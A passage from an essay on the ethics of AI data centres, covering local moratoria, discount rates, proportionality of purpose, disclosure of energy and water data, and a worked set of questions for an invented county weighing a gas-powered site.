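Local refusals can spread the burdens of data centres less fairly. Several governments in North Carolina paused approvals in 2026, and on 6 October Raleigh's council voted 7–1 for a six-month pause on certain large data centres, according to Pačes-Wiles and colleagues. Residents had asked how the city would protect working-class neighbourhoods. But a developer that can't build in Raleigh may go to a poorer place that needs the tax revenue and has fewer lawyers. A minimum standard for a whole state or country protects those places better than a series of local bans.

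People who haven't been born yet will bear much of the harm from today's carbon emissions, but they have the least say of all because no hearing can include them. Choosing a discount rate in effect means deciding how much their losses count, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the companies that gain from a high rate.

### What the computing is for

Someone can accept all the calculations so far and still think the energy is wasted or put to harmful use, because of what the computing does. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe brought purpose into the debate with *Sustainable AI* (2021). She distinguished using AI for sustainability, such as forecasting the output of wind farms, from the sustainability of AI itself, which depends on the resources needed to build and run it. A company can use AI for sustainability while its own AI is far from sustainable. She suggested judging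 whether the carbon emissions from training a model are proportionate to the task it is for.

Proportionality works well for a model with one job. If training a model to detect pipeline leaks emits 100 tonnes of greenhouse gases and the model prevents 10,000 tonnes, the training is easy to justify. Proportionality is harder to apply to a gigawatt fleet that is used for both cancer research and advertising, and whose owner can move the chips to other work next year. A carbon price would partly solve this, because users would have to decide whether each task was worth its full cost. Without one, judging a fleet by its purpose requires information about the developer's actual mix of work, which outsiders rarely have.

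Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel, in *Beware of sustainable AI!* (2024), warn against misusing the label "sustainable". They consider what AI achieves and what harm it does, both environmentally and socially. A solar-powered data centre may do little environmental harm while the work it does is socially harmful, and calling it sustainable hides the social harm. Vega (2026), in *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse*, similarly warns that AI can serve as greenwashing when it offers superficial fixes without changing production. Few industries would pass on all four counts, though, which is more a reason to drop the label, or to say which count it refers to, than to single out AI.

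The sharpest disagreements over purpose concern safety much more than the environment. Many people who work on AI safety believe that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. If one of them thinks a site adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, they would put the expected harm at $1 billion a year, which is more than the carbon harm from running the site on gas. Many of them think the risk is far higher, and for them clean power makes a dangerous project only slightly less bad. It could even make things worse if it wins public support for a site that people would otherwise have stopped.

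An optimist can reach an equally one-sided result in favor of building. If a site brings forward a medical advance worth $1 trillion a year by one day, that day is worth about $2.7 billion, which roughly equals three years of carbon harm from powering the site with gas. An optimist may therefore accept dirty power for a time, just as a hospital runs diesel generators in a blackout.

A better estimate of emissions is unlikely to change either side's mind. Both would respond to evidence about how dangerous or useful the next models will be, and about whether this site affects when they arrive. Both calculations also multiply an enormous stake by a guessed probability. This method can justify or forbid nearly any site, so it deserves some suspicion. Bakshi mentions philosophers who think it is irrational to let tiny probabilities govern a decision.

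The optimist's case for accepting dirty power "for a time" makes sense only with a fixed end date and a penalty for missing it. Unlike a hospital, which switches off its backup generators when grid power returns, a developer that has paid for turbines has a reason to keep running them. Mississippi's regulator let some of the "temporary" turbines at Southaven run past their deadline.

### The duty to disclose

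Every argument above needs facts that developers have and the public usually doesn't. The argument about harm depends on how many hours the turbines run, the one about justice on who pays for the new power lines, and the one about purpose on what the chips are used for. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni et al., 2025) argues for disclosure. It reports that in May 2025, models whose developers had disclosed nothing about their environmental impact accounted for 84% of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models.

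They argue that when companies publish no data, people rely on bad numbers instead. For example, the claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a web search goes back to a remark about cost by the chairman of Google's parent company. The claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes comes from a 2019 estimate for an unusual search through many possible model designs, not ordinary training.

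The second number is still being cited. In January 2026 Vega wrote that training one large language model can produce more than 280 tonnes of CO2, comparable to the lifetime emissions of several cars. That is much too low for a current frontier model. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, takes about 400 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation. At 1.3 kW per GPU, including cooling, on an average American grid, the run would emit over 160,000 tonnes, or nearly 600 times as much. Critics of AI are among those repeating the figure, which once overstated AI's emissions but now greatly understates those of the largest runs.

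Missing data also affects what residents conclude. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues asked ten people to judge a hypothetical data centre expansion using maps and documents, and gave half of them an AI assistant as well. One participant couldn't find figures for water withdrawals and used a different water measure without being sure it was right. Another assumed that data centres would reduce unemployment by hiring many local people, though most hire few. The study is too small to show how common this is, but residents at a public meeting would probably make similar guesses if the developer had withheld the figures.

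Companies reply that energy data would reveal trade secrets, such as how efficiently they serve a model or how large their next one is. That is plausible for figures on a particular model, at least while it is new, but much less convincing for a site's yearly electricity use, water use and exhaust emissions. Anyone with a satellite image can already estimate the site's power, so secrecy mainly makes the estimate less accurate. Publishing site totals a few months late would address most of the remaining concern about trade secrets.

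Companies also complain that critics will misuse whatever they publish. But Google's figure for a median prompt could mislead people in the company's favor, since they could easily mistake a true statement about short questions for one about AI as a whole. A duty to disclose should therefore cover totals and averages as well as medians.

The duty to disclose is stronger towards some people than others. People who breathe a site's exhaust have the strongest claim to know what is in it, and they should be told before the permit hearing. Customers have a claim to know roughly how much energy their own use takes. The general public has a weaker claim to figures for any one site but a strong claim to totals, because governments need them to plan power plants. The IEA asks for more systematic disclosure for that reason.

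### Questions for a proposed site

The order of the questions matters, because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. For example, in an invented county called Larkfield, a developer wants to build a site with 600 MW of IT power. Including cooling, the site would need 750 MW at full load and use about 5.3 TWh a year at an average of 80% of that load. Clean power would take two years to arrive, and the developer wants to burn gas onsite until then. It expects a profit of $1.5 billion a year.

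1. **Has the developer committed itself to the basic facts?** It has given Larkfield binding figures for power and turbines but hasn't named its source of water. The county should stop there until it does.

2. **Would the computing be acceptable if the power were perfectly clean?** The developer plans to use a third of the site to train frontier models. A resident who thinks such training is too dangerous should oppose the site on that ground, and nothing below should change her mind. Everyone else can go on.

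3. **How much harm would the power do, compared with what would happen otherwise?** Two years on gas would emit about 5.3 million tonnes, which is $1.1 billion of harm at the EPA's price. If the developer would build the same gas plant in the next state after a refusal, Larkfield would protect its own air by refusing but hardly reduce emissions at all. Suppose it wouldn't.

4. **Could the developer avoid the harm for less than the harm costs?** Better exhaust controls would cost $15 million a year and prevent $40 million of damage to health, so the county should insist on them. Waiting for clean power would avoid the $1.1 billion of carbon harm but forgo $3 billion of profit. The gas is therefore defensible only if at least $1.1 billion of that profit, a little over a third, is a real gain to society and not just money taken from rivals. Benefits to customers beyond the price they pay would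 make the test easier to pass.

5. **Do the people who bear the remaining costs have a say and a share?** Most of the exhaust would drift over a village just outside the county line, which has no vote on the permit and would get none of the tax. Larkfield could invite the village to the negotiations and assign it part of the revenue. If it won't, the site fails here, even though it passed on total costs and benefits.

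6. **What happens if the developer breaks its promises?** Once the clean power is ready, it might cost $50 per MWh more than gas, so staying on gas would save about $260 million a year. A promise to stop is worth little against that. A deposit of $560 million for each extra year of gas, equal to the carbon harm, would make it cheaper to switch.

Larkfield has a reasonable case for approving the site if the developer names its water source, fits the controls, pays the village and puts down the deposit. If the developer refuses the deposit, the county should assume that it will burn gas for much longer than the two years planned. Five years of gas would cause $2.8 billion in carbon harm, while the profit gained by not waiting would still be only $3 billion.
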